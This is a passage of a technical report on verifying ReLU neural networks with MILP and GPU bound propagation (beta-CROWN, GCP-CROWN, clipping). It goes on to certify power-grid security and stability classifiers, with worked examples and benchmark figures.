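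Even so, most people who put a ReLU network into a MILP still use the four inequalities of the big-M encoding. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) and *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) both describe it as the most common choice, and *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) attributes its popularity to its simplicity. Much recent work instead changes the network itself, by pruning, training or exact rewriting, so that the same encoding has fewer 0/1 variables and smaller constants.

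## Beta-CROWN and branch-and-bound on graphics processors

For a ReLU network, the linear program that a MILP solver solves at each node has variables for every neuron and several inequalities for each unstable one, so computing a single bound can take seconds. Bunel and colleagues' branch-and-bound verifier, usually called BaBSR after its branching rule, had the same problem. On a benchmark network with 3,172 ReLUs, it took an average of 2,368 seconds per query and explored only about 1,000 branches in that time, which is more than two seconds per branch.

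Graphics processors (GPUs) do little to speed up the simplex method. A GPU is fast when it applies the same simple operation to thousands of numbers at once, as in the matrix multiplications that run a neural network. The simplex method takes a long series of steps, each depending on the one before, and different branches need different steps.

The alternative is to compute bounds using little more than matrix multiplication. CROWN, a bound propagation method from 2018, does this for a network without splits. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) extended it to the branches of a search tree. Using BaBSR's branching rule, the verifier examined about 510,000 branches per query in an average of 226 seconds, or less than half a millisecond per branch.

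### Bounding a network by backward substitution

As in the previous section, z is the input to a neuron and y = max(z, 0) is its output. Suppose we want an upper bound on f over a box of inputs, where f is a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer:

f = w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ + c.

For each unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, CROWN replaces the ReLU by two straight lines:

αz ≤ y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

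The upper line is the top side of the triangle relaxation. The lower line passes through the origin with slope α. Any slope from 0 to 1 is valid, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

If a neuron's weight in f is positive, a larger y makes f larger, so an upper bound on f has to use the upper line. If the weight is negative, it uses the lower line. Stable neurons need no approximation. The result is an upper bound on f that is linear in the z values of that layer. Each z is itself a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before, so the verifier substitutes that sum and repeats the procedure one layer further back. When it reaches the input, it has

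f ≤ a₁x₁ + … + aₘxₘ + c₀ for every x in the box.

The right-hand side can be maximised without a solver, because it is largest when each input with a positive coefficient takes its highest value and each input with a negative coefficient takes its lowest. For a box with centre x̂ and half-width ε, the maximum is a·x̂ + ε(|a₁| + … + |aₘ|) + c₀.

The lines depend on l and u, the bounds on each neuron's input, which are called intermediate bounds. CROWN can compute these in the same way, by treating each hidden neuron in turn as the output. Wang and colleagues use lower bounds on a margin, which are equivalent with the signs reversed.

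The two-neuron example from the previous section shows what this gains over intervals. It has z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = 2x₁ + x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1, and the task is to prove that f = y₂ − y₁ is at most 1.5. Interval arithmetic gives f ≤ 3. For backward substitution, y₂ has a positive weight and takes its upper line, z₂/2 + 1.5, while y₁ takes its lower line, αz₁. Therefore

f ≤ z₂/2 + 1.5 − αz₁ = (1 − α)x₁ + (0.5 − α)x₂ + 1.5.

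With α = 0, the maximum over the box is 1 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 3, which is no better than the interval bound. With α = 1, the x₁ terms cancel and the maximum is 2. No other α gives a tighter bound here, and the relaxed MILP gives the same bound.

α-CROWN, a later version of the method, chooses the slopes by optimisation. It calculates how the bound changes with each α and moves all of them a small step in the direction that tightens it. Since every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, it can stop after any number of steps and use the best bound so far.

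### A multiplier for each split

A bound of 2 doesn't prove that f ≤ 1.5, so the verifier has to branch. Suppose it splits neuron 1. In the branch z₁ < 0, y₁ is 0 and the bound becomes

f ≤ x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.5.

Its maximum over the box is 3, at x₁ = x₂ = 1. But z₁ is 2 at that input, so the input is outside the branch. CROWN can set y₁ to 0 in this branch, but it cannot exclude the inputs that the split rules out. A linear program would include z₁ ≤ 0 as a constraint.

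Wang and colleagues bring the constraint back with a Lagrange multiplier, a number β ≥ 0 that multiplies the constraint and enters the bound. In this branch −βz₁ is never negative, so adding it to the right-hand side keeps the inequality true:

f ≤ (1 − β)x₁ + (0.5 − β)x₂ + 1.5.

With β = 0.5, the maximum is 2 instead of 3. The extra term lowers the bound at inputs with z₁ > 0, where the bound doesn't need to hold, which removes the false maximum at x₁ = x₂ = 1.

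Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, though not always a useful one. β = 0 gives CROWN's bound of 3, and β = 2 gives 4. The verifier can therefore optimise β and α together by gradient steps. Stopping early may leave the bound looser, but in exact arithmetic it cannot produce a false proof.

In a deep network, each split neuron has its own β. The sign of the added term depends on the branch, so for z ≥ 0 the term is +βz. The verifier adds this term to the neuron's coefficient when the backward pass reaches that layer. This is a small change to an existing CROWN program and adds little computation to a pass. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues took 20 gradient steps per bound. For the 3,172-ReLU network, they took up to 1,024 subproblems from the queue at a time, split each in two, and bounded all the resulting branches together on one GPU.

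### What the multipliers achieve

Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed intermediate bounds, the best α and β give exactly the same bound as a linear program with the triangle relaxation and all the split constraints. Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program whose solutions each give a valid bound on the original and whose best solution gives the original's exact optimum. The two bounds match because α and β are the dual's variables in another form. In the branch z₁ < 0, for example, the linear program also gives 2. With only 20 gradient steps, β-CROWN may end up slightly above the linear program's value, but it is much faster.

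Beta-CROWN can also give a tighter bound than that linear program if it improves the intermediate bounds. Since z₂ = x₁ + z₁, z₂ can't exceed 1 in the branch z₁ < 0, although the bound computed before the split was 3. With the new bound, f ≤ 1 in this branch. In the branch z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ is at least −1 instead of −3, so the upper line for neuron 2 becomes 0.75z₂ + 0.75 and the bound on f falls from 2 to 1.5. Splitting neuron 1 would then be just enough to prove the property. A linear program with fixed intermediate bounds can't make this improvement, because l and u are constants in its constraints.

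Each hidden neuron needs its own α and β variables for its own bounds, so the number of variables grows with the square of both the depth and the width of the network. Wang and colleagues reduce this number by sharing variables among the neurons of a layer, but they still found that recomputing the intermediate bounds at every branch took too much computation. In their experiments, they computed these bounds once before branching and then updated only those of the neurons that had been split. The method's ability to find bounds tighter than the linear program's therefore helps mainly at the start of the search. After that, the verifier relies on examining many branches quickly.

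The multipliers also make the search complete. Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, the network is linear in each branch, and the exact answer depends only on the box and the split constraints. CROWN does not use the split constraints, so a search built on CROWN alone may never resolve such a branch. An earlier GPU verifier, Fast-and-Complete, had to call a linear programming solver for these branches. With β, every local optimum of the remaining optimisation problem is global, and gradient steps with a suitable step size converge to the exact answer.

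Some combinations of splits contain no inputs. For instance, two neurons with inputs x − 0.5 and −x can't both be active. If both have the multiplier β, the added terms are β(x − 0.5) − βx = −0.5β, so the upper bound falls without limit as β grows and the verifier can discard the branch. Completeness matters less in practice because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the verifier usually finishes or runs out of time before it has split every unstable neuron.

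### Which neuron to split

With fixed intermediate bounds, splitting neuron 1 does not improve the bound in the example. The branch z₁ < 0 has a bound of 2, as above. In the branch z₁ ≥ 0, y₁ equals z₁ and the bound is 1.5 − 0.5x₂. This reaches 2 at x₂ = −1, and no value of β lowers it.

Splitting neuron 2 finishes the proof, as it did for the MILP solver. The branch z₂ < 0 again has a bound of 0, and in the branch z₂ ≥ 0, choosing α = 1 for neuron 1 gives f ≤ z₂ − z₁ = x₁ ≤ 1.

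The difference comes from the lines that bound the two neurons. The upper line for neuron 2 is 1.5 at z₂ = 0, where the true output is 0, and this constant enters the bound on f directly. The lower line for neuron 1 passes through the origin and adds no constant. The BaBSR rule is meant to find neurons like neuron 2. It quickly estimates how much splitting each unstable neuron would improve the bound and picks the one with the highest estimate.

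Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the few neurons that BaBSR rates highest, uses bound propagation to estimate the bounds that would follow from splitting each, and picks the one with the largest improvement. In the example, it would find that splitting neuron 1 gives the worse branch a bound of 2, while splitting neuron 2 gives it a bound of 1. Each decision takes longer, but on the 3,172-ReLU network FSB cut the average number of branches from about 510,000 to 208,000 and the average time from 226 to 118 seconds.

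### Speed on image classifiers

That network, CIFAR-10 Base, is a small convolutional classifier with a standard set of 100 queries. Each query tests whether changes of up to some ε to one image can make the network give it one particular wrong label. Queries time out after an hour and then count as 3,600 seconds in the mean. Most of the figures below come from Wang and colleagues, but the last two rows come from *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022).

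| Verifier | How it computes bounds | Mean time (s) | Mean branches | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPplanet | MIP solver that splits neurons at random | 2,850 | – | 68% |
| BaBSR | Linear programs | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36% |
| Fast-and-Complete | CROWN on a GPU, without split constraints | 695 | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR rule | CROWN with α and β | 226 | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN, FSB rule | CROWN with α and β | 118 | 208,018 | 3% |
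| Gurobi with α-CROWN bounds | MILP solver | 336 | 8,523 | 3% |
| GCP-CROWN | β-CROWN with cutting planes | 4 | 2,581 | 0% |

Timeouts dominate these means. Three timeouts account for 108 of the 118 seconds in β-CROWN's mean, so it averaged only about ten seconds on the queries it solved. BaBSR took about 1,700 seconds on the queries it solved. Wang and colleagues took the older verifiers' times from earlier publications rather than rerunning them, so part of the difference is due to hardware, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Comparing BaBSR with the version of β-CROWN that uses the same branching rule shows that most of the gain came from computing bounds faster, not from better choices of which neuron to branch on.

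The comparison with MIPplanet is less informative, because a solver that splits neurons at random is a weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues instead gave Gurobi the intermediate bounds from α-CROWN, much as Tjeng and colleagues did with their own bounds. Gurobi then timed out on 3% of the queries, the same as β-CROWN. On a wider network from the same benchmark, Gurobi solved every query but took longer on average, while β-CROWN timed out on 2%. At this size, a MILP solver with good bounds is slower than β-CROWN but about as likely to finish.

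This is not true for larger networks. On CNN-B-Adv, which has about 16,600 ReLUs, Gurobi proved robustness for 27% of 200 images and β-CROWN for 46.5%.

Wang and colleagues also used MILP inside β-CROWN. For four small, fully connected digit-classification networks with layers of 100 or 200 neurons, they used 80% of the time budget to compute some of the intermediate bounds with a MILP solver before branching. On the smallest network, β-CROWN proved 69.9% of 1,000 images robust, compared with 51% for PRIMA, the best of the incomplete verifiers they tested. They report that the tighter bounds helped on these networks but that MILP is too slow to compute them on larger ones.

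### Many loose bounds or one tight one

A semidefinite relaxation also represents products of pairs of neuron values, so it can capture how neurons vary together, which the triangle relaxation does not. Its bounds are often much tighter than those from linear relaxations, but they take a long time to compute. SDP-FO, a semidefinite verifier that runs on GPUs, takes two to three hours for a single query.

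Wang and colleagues compared the verified accuracy of SDP-FO and β-CROWN, which is a proven lower bound on a network's adversarial accuracy. They tested seven networks on 200 images each, with a time limit for β-CROWN. β-CROWN's verified accuracy was higher on all seven, by 2 to 27 percentage points. The largest difference was on a digit-recognition network with ε = 0.3, where SDP-FO verified 43.4% of images and took more than 20 hours per image, while β-CROWN verified 70.5% and took an average of 21 seconds. Attacks showed that this network's adversarial accuracy was at most 76.5%. CROWN without branching verified 1%.

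The SDP-FO accuracies are those its developers published, and the method sometimes fails to converge, so these accuracies may understate what the relaxation could achieve. But Wang and colleagues also compared the two methods' bounds for 100 images on each of two networks. β-CROWN's bound was tighter for every image, and it took three minutes, while SDP-FO took an average of 178. A linear program with the triangle relaxation gave much looser bounds than either. This suggests that a loose relaxation can beat a tight one if it is fast enough to apply to very many branches. Size is still a problem, however. On CNN-B-Adv, β-CROWN verified 46.5% of the images as robust, and attacks showed that at most 65% were, which left almost a fifth of the images undecided.

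### Cutting planes

MILP solvers also use cutting planes, which β-CROWN lacked. A cutting plane, or cut, is an inequality that every solution of the MILP satisfies but some solutions of its relaxation don't. Anderson and colleagues' inequalities for single neurons are an example. General solvers find other kinds, which may link neurons in several layers. Zhang and colleagues noticed that Gurobi needed very little branching to solve some queries on which fast verifiers timed out, and they traced this to Gurobi's cuts.

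β-CROWN couldn't use such cuts, because its multipliers apply only to constraints on one neuron's input. Cuts can involve the inputs and outputs of neurons in any layer, and also the 0/1 variables a, which don't appear in bound propagation at all. Zhang and colleagues went back to the dual of the full MILP relaxation and derived a backward pass that allows for any linear inequality of this kind. Each cut gets its own multiplier β ≥ 0, and again any value gives a valid bound. They call the method GCP-CROWN.

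The example shows how a cut enters the bound. Anderson and colleagues' inequality for neuron 2 was y₂ ≤ x₂ + 1 + a₂. Take 3/8 of this inequality, 3/8 of y₂ ≤ z₂ + 3(1 − a₂), and 1/4 of y₂ ≤ 3a₂. When we add them together, a₂ cancels and the sum is

y₂ ≤ 0.75(x₁ + x₂) + 1.5 = 0.75z₁ + 1.5.

With α = 0.75, y₁ is at least 0.75z₁, so f = y₂ − y₁ ≤ 1.5. The cut therefore proves the property without a split, and the bound matches the linear program's bound with the same inequality.

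Finding good cuts is hard, so Zhang and colleagues use a commercial MILP solver, CPLEX, with its branching switched off. CPLEX runs on the CPU while the GPU continues branch-and-bound, and the verifier adds new cuts as they arrive. The cuts are valid for the whole input domain and hence for every branch. If CPLEX finds none in time, the method reduces to β-CROWN. Most verifiers work on the branch with the worst bound first, but GCP-CROWN starts with the easiest branches so that stronger cuts are available when it reaches the hard ones.

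On CIFAR-10 Base, the mean time fell from 118 to 4 seconds and the mean number of branches from 208,000 to 2,600. GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every query for all three networks in the benchmark. On a harder set of 30 queries, it proved 22 or 23 (the paper's text and table give different counts), about twice as many as the version of β-CROWN entered in the 2021 competition.

The gain was much smaller on CNN-B-Adv, where verified accuracy rose from 46.5% to 48.5%. One possible reason is that CPLEX has to handle a much larger MILP and finds fewer useful cuts in the time available.

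### Tightening the intermediate bounds during the search

Cuts tighten the relaxation but leave the intermediate bounds as they were before branching. In the example, the split alone did not help, but recomputing the bounds on z₂ was enough to complete the proof. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives two ways to recompute intermediate bounds during the search with little computation. Both use linear constraints on the input that the verifier has already computed. For instance, in a branch with z₁ ≤ 0, the inputs must satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.

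Complete clipping applies such a constraint to the bounds of individual neurons. To bound z₂ in this branch, it subtracts β times the constraint:

z₂ ≤ 2x₁ + x₂ − β(x₁ + x₂) = (2 − β)x₁ + (1 − β)x₂.

The maximum over the box is |2 − β| + |1 − β|. This is piecewise linear in β, with corners at β = 1 and β = 2, so the minimum must be at one of these corners or at β = 0. Setting β = 1 gives z₂ ≤ 1, which is exact. With many inputs the function has more corners, but sorting them is enough to find the best one. With several constraints, the method optimises one multiplier at a time, and the result is valid but may not be the best possible.

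Zhou and colleagues compared complete clipping with Gurobi, which they stopped after ten simplex steps per problem. The errors in the bounds were similar, but a round of clipping took 0.0028 seconds on the GPU, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds.

Relaxed clipping takes even less computation. It shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains every input satisfying the constraint, then re-evaluates the stored linear bounds of all neurons over the smaller box. Zhou and colleagues illustrate it with x₁ between −1 and 2, x₂ between −2 and 1, and the constraint x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 ≤ 0. Since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ can be at most 1, and since x₁ is at least −1, x₂ must be at least 5/7. The new box has about 6% of the original area. Over the original box, a neuron's input of 5x₁ − x₂ − 7 could reach 5, but over the new box it is always negative, so the neuron becomes stable.

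Relaxed clipping does not shrink the input box when the constraint is x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The constraint cuts the square along its diagonal, and the smallest box around the remaining triangle is the original square, so only complete clipping helps.

A failed proof can also supply a constraint, which is useful when the verifier splits the input domain instead of the neurons. Before any split, choosing α = 1 gave f ≤ 1.5 − 0.5x₂, which proves the property only where x₂ ≥ 0. Choosing α = 0.5 gives f ≤ 1.5 + 0.5x₁, which proves it where x₁ ≤ 0. Only the quarter of the square with x₁ > 0 and x₂ < 0 remains. Propagating bounds again over that quarter gives f ≤ 4/3, which completes the proof without branching.

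Zhou and colleagues tested clipping on three benchmarks in which the verifier splits the inputs. The table gives the total time for all the properties verified.

| Networks | Without clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural controllers | 142.3 million subproblems, 115 s | 92.4 million, 99 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 7.2 million, 281 s | 3.1 million, 151 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
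| Computer systems | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.7 million, 1,194 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping removed 96% of the subproblems for the controllers but cut the running time by only about a quarter, because each subproblem took longer. For the computer-system networks, it halved the number of subproblems but nearly doubled the running time. The number of subproblems is therefore a poor measure of speed, and relaxed clipping looks like the safer default.

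The benefit of complete clipping is clearer on very long searches. In two problems about the stability of neural controllers for a drone, the verifier without clipping did not finish either within three days. With complete clipping, it solved them in 22 and 29 hours, while with relaxed clipping it took 58 hours on the easier problem and timed out on the other.

For image classifiers, where the verifier splits neurons, the improvement was smaller. Clipping raised the number of properties that β-CROWN verified from 119 to 126 on one benchmark of larger networks and from 135 to 140 on another. Clipping also works with activation functions other than the ReLU. So does GenBaB, an extension of the branching method that appears later in this report with the AC power flow equations.

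### Searching from the counterexample side

When a verifier minimises a margin, the lower bound serves as the proof, and all these methods tighten it. To get an upper bound, β-CROWN runs the network on the input at which its linear bound is lowest. An attack such as projected gradient descent may find an input that gives a tighter upper bound. If the best input found is far from the worst case, a verifier may spend a long time branching on a property that is false.

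Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, look for this input by solving a nonlinear optimisation problem. They write each unstable neuron's input as the difference between two numbers that can't be negative:

z = p − q, y = p, p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, pq = 0.

The last condition, called a complementarity constraint, forces at least one of p and q to be zero. If z = 3, then p = 3 and q = 0, and if z = −3, then p = 0 and q = 3. The output p therefore equals max(z, 0) exactly, without any 0/1 variables. A solver for smooth nonlinear problems can work on the whole network at once. It may stop at a solution that is only locally optimal, but any solution corresponds to a real input, and running the network on that input gives a valid upper bound.

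E-Globe combines these upper bounds with lower bounds from β-CROWN and stops when the gap between them is smaller than a chosen tolerance. It also uses the nonlinear solution to guide branching, by raising the FSB score of splits that agree with the pattern of active neurons at a suspected worst case. Each split changes only a few constraints, so the solver starts again from its previous solution. This made the solver two to five times faster in the one case that Li and colleagues report.

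They tested the upper bounds on 100 CIFAR-10 images and a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. For changes of up to 0.03, the nonlinear solver's bound was on average 0.003 above the true minimum, and projected gradient descent's was 0.204 above. But projected gradient descent took only 0.002 seconds, while the solver took up to 30, so a fairer comparison would let projected gradient descent restart thousands of times.

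There is less evidence for the complete verifier. Li and colleagues show its speed on a single image, for which a MILP solver needed more than 2,000 seconds. The speedup grew with the tolerance, so part of it comes from accepting a less exact answer. They describe E-Globe as formally incomplete because it can stop with an interval that contains zero, which leaves the property undecided.

The published pseudocode also contains a soundness error. It sets the overall lower bound to the largest of the branches' lower bounds, so one safe branch would be enough to certify the whole input domain. It should use the smallest, as β-CROWN does, because the worst case may lie in any open branch.

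## Classifiers that label grid operating points safe or unsafe

Researchers tested the verifiers in the last two sections mainly on image classifiers. In 2019, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis published what they believe was the first framework for verifying neural networks in power systems, which they revised in 2020. Their networks label an operating point of the grid safe or unsafe, and they verify these networks by solving a MILP with Gurobi. An operator could use such a network to screen many operating points quickly and run the slow calculations only on those that look critical.

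The inputs are mostly the power outputs of generators and wind farms. Each is scaled from 0 at its lowest possible value to 1 at its highest, so ε is a fraction of an input's full range.

### Two questions about a label

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis use two MILPs. The first fixes ε and searches the box around an operating point for a point with a different label, as when calculating adversarial accuracy.

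The second leaves ε free and finds the largest region in which the label stays constant. For an operating point x̂ that the network labels safe, the problem is to

minimise ε, subject to |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ| ≤ ε for every input i, and y₂ ≥ y₁,

where y₁ and y₂ are the outputs for "safe" and "unsafe", and the ReLU encoding ties them to x. The minimum is the distance to the nearest input that the network labels unsafe, so every closer input is certain to keep the label "safe". For a point labelled unsafe, the last inequality is reversed. A variant of this problem maximises some other quantity, such as wind power, over all inputs labelled safe.

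### Excluding operating points that cannot occur

The first test case is a 9-bus grid with three generators, a wind farm of up to 300 MW and one load that varies between 0 and 200 MW. A point is safe if, under the DC equations, the generators and lines stay within their limits after the loss of any one of six lines. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis labelled 10,000 points this way and trained a network with three hidden layers of 50 neurons.

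The network has four inputs: two of the generators, the variable load and the wind farm. The third generator is at the slack bus, so its output follows from the power balance:

P_G1 = P_L1 + P_L2 + P_L3 − P_G2 − P_G3 − P_W1.

Many combinations of the four inputs would push the slack generator beyond its limits. An operator can reject those points with a single sum, so the network's label for them doesn't matter. A verifier that searches the whole box will still find them, so Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis require the right-hand side to stay within the generator's limits. This constraint is linear, so the problem is still a MILP.

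The wind query shows why the constraint is needed. Without it, the solver sets the other generation and the load to zero and raises the wind farm's output to 97.4% of capacity. The network labels this point safe, even though the slack generator would have to absorb all that power. With the constraint, the highest wind output labeled safe is 90.3% of capacity, or 271 MW, compared with a true maximum of 277.5 MW.

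The table gives the answers for this network (dense) and for a version with 80% of its weights removed (sparse). Sizes are percentages of each input's range.

| Query on the 9-bus grid | Network | Without power balance | With power balance | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest "unsafe" box around maximum generation and load | Dense | 50.7% | 54.4% | 53.7% |
| | Sparse | 48.7% | 54.4% | 53.7% |
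| Largest "safe" box around minimum generation and load | Dense | 29.2% | 29.3% | 31.7% |
| | Sparse | 32.7% | 32.7% | 31.7% |
| Highest wind output with a safe label | Dense | 97.4% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
| | Sparse | 99.1% | 89.0% | 92.5% |

The power balance brings the "unsafe" box much closer to its true size but barely changes the "safe" box. The true values for the first and third queries come from solving the DC problem with its security limits directly. That method can prove only that a region is unsafe, so Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis estimated the true "safe" box from very many samples.

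A box that covers 32.7% of the range of each of four inputs fills only about 1% of the input space.

### Removing weights to make verification faster

To make the sparse network, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis retrained the dense one while gradually setting weights to zero, until 20% remained nonzero. Test accuracy fell from 98.3% to 97.8%. For a set of queries with the load and wind held fixed, the average solving time on a laptop fell from 5.5 seconds to 0.3. The speedup was larger for the "safe" box in the table, which took 502 seconds with the dense network and 3.3 with the sparse one.

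They attribute the gain to fewer 0/1 variables. A neuron that adds 10 values instead of 50 usually has a narrower range, so the verifier can more often show that the neuron is stable. Tjeng and colleagues' digit network also became easier to verify after pruning.

Tightening the neurons' bounds by interval arithmetic before the search helped less reliably. It cut the solve time of 3.3 seconds to 1.1, but with the power balance included, it raised the dense network's time on the same query from 473 seconds to 818.

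A test on a 162-bus grid used a network with 17 inputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons. The security criterion covered the loss of any one of 24 critical lines. The task was to find how far one can move from zero generation before the network labels some point safe. With the dense network, Gurobi had no answer after 50 minutes. With a sparse network, made by removing weights, it took 22 seconds, or 30 with interval bounds, when the power balance was included. Without the power balance, the sparse network took between 9 and 20 minutes.

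The power balance also raised the answer from 59.4% to 65.5%, closer to the true value of 66.2%. In 17 dimensions, a box of that size fills less than 0.1% of the input space.

### A certified label can be wrong

The MILP correctly proves that the sparse 9-bus network labels every input in the 32.7% box safe. But the true safe box reaches only to about 31.7%, so some points in the certified box are unsafe and the network mislabels them.

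This can happen because neither MILP contains the grid's line limits. Each compares the network's two outputs. If the grid's true security boundary crosses a box in which the label is constant, the label is wrong on one side of the boundary, but the certificate is still valid.

Comparing a certified box with the true one also shows which kind of error the network makes. On the 162-bus grid, the network labels a point at a distance of 65.5% as safe, although no secure point exists within 66.2%, so an operator who relied on the network would accept an insecure point. On the 9-bus grid, with the power balance included, both networks label every point within 54.4% of maximum generation and load as unsafe, including a secure point at 53.7%, which causes only a false alarm.

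To evaluate a whole test set, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis run the first MILP for each correctly classified sample. If the solver finds an input within ε of the sample that gets the other label, they calculate whether that input is really safe. The network is right if the input's true status differs from the sample's; otherwise, the input is an adversarial example.

This procedure can miss errors because it checks only the one input that the solver returns, and there may be an adversarial example elsewhere in the box. It also checks no input when the network's label is constant across the box, so it cannot detect a true boundary that is missing from the network's classification. The reported share of adversarial examples is therefore a lower bound on the share of boxes that contain an error.

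### Retraining on the errors

For the sparse 9-bus network, the solver found adversarial examples for 1.3% of the test samples at ε = 1% and for 2.9% at ε = 10%, in addition to the 2.2% that the network already misclassified. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis then ran the same search on the 8,500 training samples. They found 1,152 adversarial examples, added them to the training set with their correct labels, and retrained the network. Accuracy on the unchanged test set rose from 97.8% to 99.5%, and the share of test samples with adversarial examples fell to 0.7% at ε = 1% and 0.9% at ε = 10%.

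Adversarial accuracy hardly changed for perturbations above 1%, because many of the label changes at that size are correct. Adversarial accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a security classifier unless someone checks whether the inputs that change the label are actually safe or unsafe.

According to IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2022), one can repeat this retraining until the network reaches a desired level of robustness, and networks are expected to enter safety-critical use once operators have such certificates and are satisfied with the performance. The 9-bus result is encouraging, but it comes from one round of retraining on a small grid. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis also report no comparison with 1,152 extra samples chosen more simply, such as at random near the boundary, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on the verifier.

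### Stability and the AC equations

The MILPs contain only the trained network, so they also work when the labels come from a more realistic model of the grid. In a 14-bus case, a safe point had to satisfy the AC limits and be small-signal stable, meaning that the grid returns to its operating point after a small disturbance. This requires every eigenvalue of the linearised system to have a negative real part. Both conditions had to hold for each line outage considered. These checks took 0.22 seconds, compared with 0.00007 seconds for the network.

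The network was 99.8% accurate, but only 15 of the 1,500 test points were safe, so a classifier that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 99.0%. It labelled three of the 15 unsafe and made no error in the dangerous direction. Adversarial accuracy stayed above 99% for changes of up to 1%, a figure that the many unsafe samples also dominate. For three safe samples that the network had labelled correctly, the solver found nearby points that were still safe but that the network labelled unsafe. One was only 0.5% away. (The paper gives the distance of the other two as 1%, but the coordinates it prints differ by 2.5%.)

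A second 162-bus case used the AC equations with uncertain wind and demand, and had 29 inputs. Safe points were so rare that random sampling failed to find them, so Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis first used relaxations of the AC problem to prove most of the input space unsafe. This left 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the original volume. They then sampled heavily near the boundary between safe and unsafe points.

The resulting network was 90.5% accurate and labelled 609 of 13,944 unsafe test points as safe. The solver found adversarial examples for a further 4.2% of the test samples at ε = 0.1%, and for 31.6% at ε = 1%. These figures are worse than they would be for typical operating points because the sampling placed so many points close to the boundary. Even so, the network is not ready for use, and the verifier was useful mainly for showing how poorly the network had learned the boundary.

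Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis do not compare any certified region with the true one for the AC cases. The true status of a single point is easy to calculate, but finding the distance to the nearest secure point is a non-convex problem in these cases.

### Certifying a dispatch for transient stability

Errors near the boundary matter more when an optimiser uses the classifier. *Neural Networks for Encoding Dynamic Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (2020) puts a classification network into AC-OPF in place of the N-1 and small-signal constraints, which would otherwise make the problem intractable. The optimiser looks for the cheapest point that the network labels safe. If security costs money, that point will tend to lie at the predicted boundary, where classifiers make most of their mistakes.

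Su and Zhao (2024), in *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control*, also put a network into the optimisation, but they then verify a box around the solution. Transient stability means that the generators stay in step after a large disturbance, such as a short circuit. The usual test is a simulation that takes from several seconds to tens of seconds. Its result can be summarised by an index,

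TSI = 100 × (360° − δ)/(360° + δ),

where δ is the largest angle that opens up between any two generators' rotors. A positive index counts as stable.

Su and Zhao trained two five-layer networks on simulations of a 500-bus model of South Carolina's grid. One estimates the index and supplies gradients to the optimiser. The other classifies points as stable or unstable with 99.15% accuracy. They verify the classifier with α,β-CROWN, a bound propagation verifier, which first runs an attack, then applies α-CROWN without branching, and then uses β-CROWN on the cases still unresolved.

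They tested 1,000 random operating points, allowing each generator's output and each load to change by up to 5%. The attack changed the label for 63.4% of them. α-CROWN certified a constant label for 29.7% and β-CROWN for another 6.5%, which left 0.4% undecided. The average time was 0.196 seconds. The method resolved almost every query on a much larger grid than Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis's, with several hundred network inputs. But each query covered only a box around one operating point, and the attack settled most of them.

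In the control loop, the optimiser finds the cheapest dispatch whose estimated index is above a threshold λ. The verifier then checks the box around that dispatch, which in this test allows changes of 20% for renewable generation, 8% for conventional generators and 10% for loads. If the box fails, the method raises λ and solves again. If it passes, the method lowers λ to save money.

The first dispatch cost $19,035.6 and had an estimated index of 61.3, far above zero. The attack still found a label change in the box, and simulations showed that two of several hundred sampled points were unstable. After seven rounds, the loop reached a certified dispatch with an index of 63.3. This dispatch cost $22.2 (about 0.1%) more than the first and moved 25.5 MW from one generator to another.

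The certificate covers the classifier's label for every input in the box, under the fault assumed in the training simulations, but not the grid's actual stability. To check stability, Su and Zhao again simulated a large number of points from the box, and all were stable. These samples can't show that the verifier is complete, although Su and Zhao present them as a demonstration of it. They are only modest evidence that the adjusted dispatch is stable, since only two of several hundred samples failed before the adjustment. A separate network estimates the index, and the certificate doesn't cover it. That network's average error is 1.86, nearly as large as the rise in the index from 61.3 to 63.3, so λ is better understood as a setting to adjust until the classifier passes than as a measured safety margin.

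Their box also lets every input vary independently, so it includes combinations in which supply and demand don't match. The 9-bus case showed that an attack can exploit such points, so some of the 63.4% may be failures at points that could never occur. *Robustness Certification of Neural Networks for Power System Transient Stability Assessment* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) addresses both this problem and the question of true stability. Its certification includes the grid's physical constraints and gives a lower bound on the share of robust cases. For the upper bound, the method uses optimisation to find the most suspicious inputs, then checks whether they are really stable. Lu, Zhou and colleagues tested it on a ten-generator model of New England and on a real regional grid, and used the certified rates to choose among networks with similar accuracy.

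### Proving that no unsafe point gets a safe label

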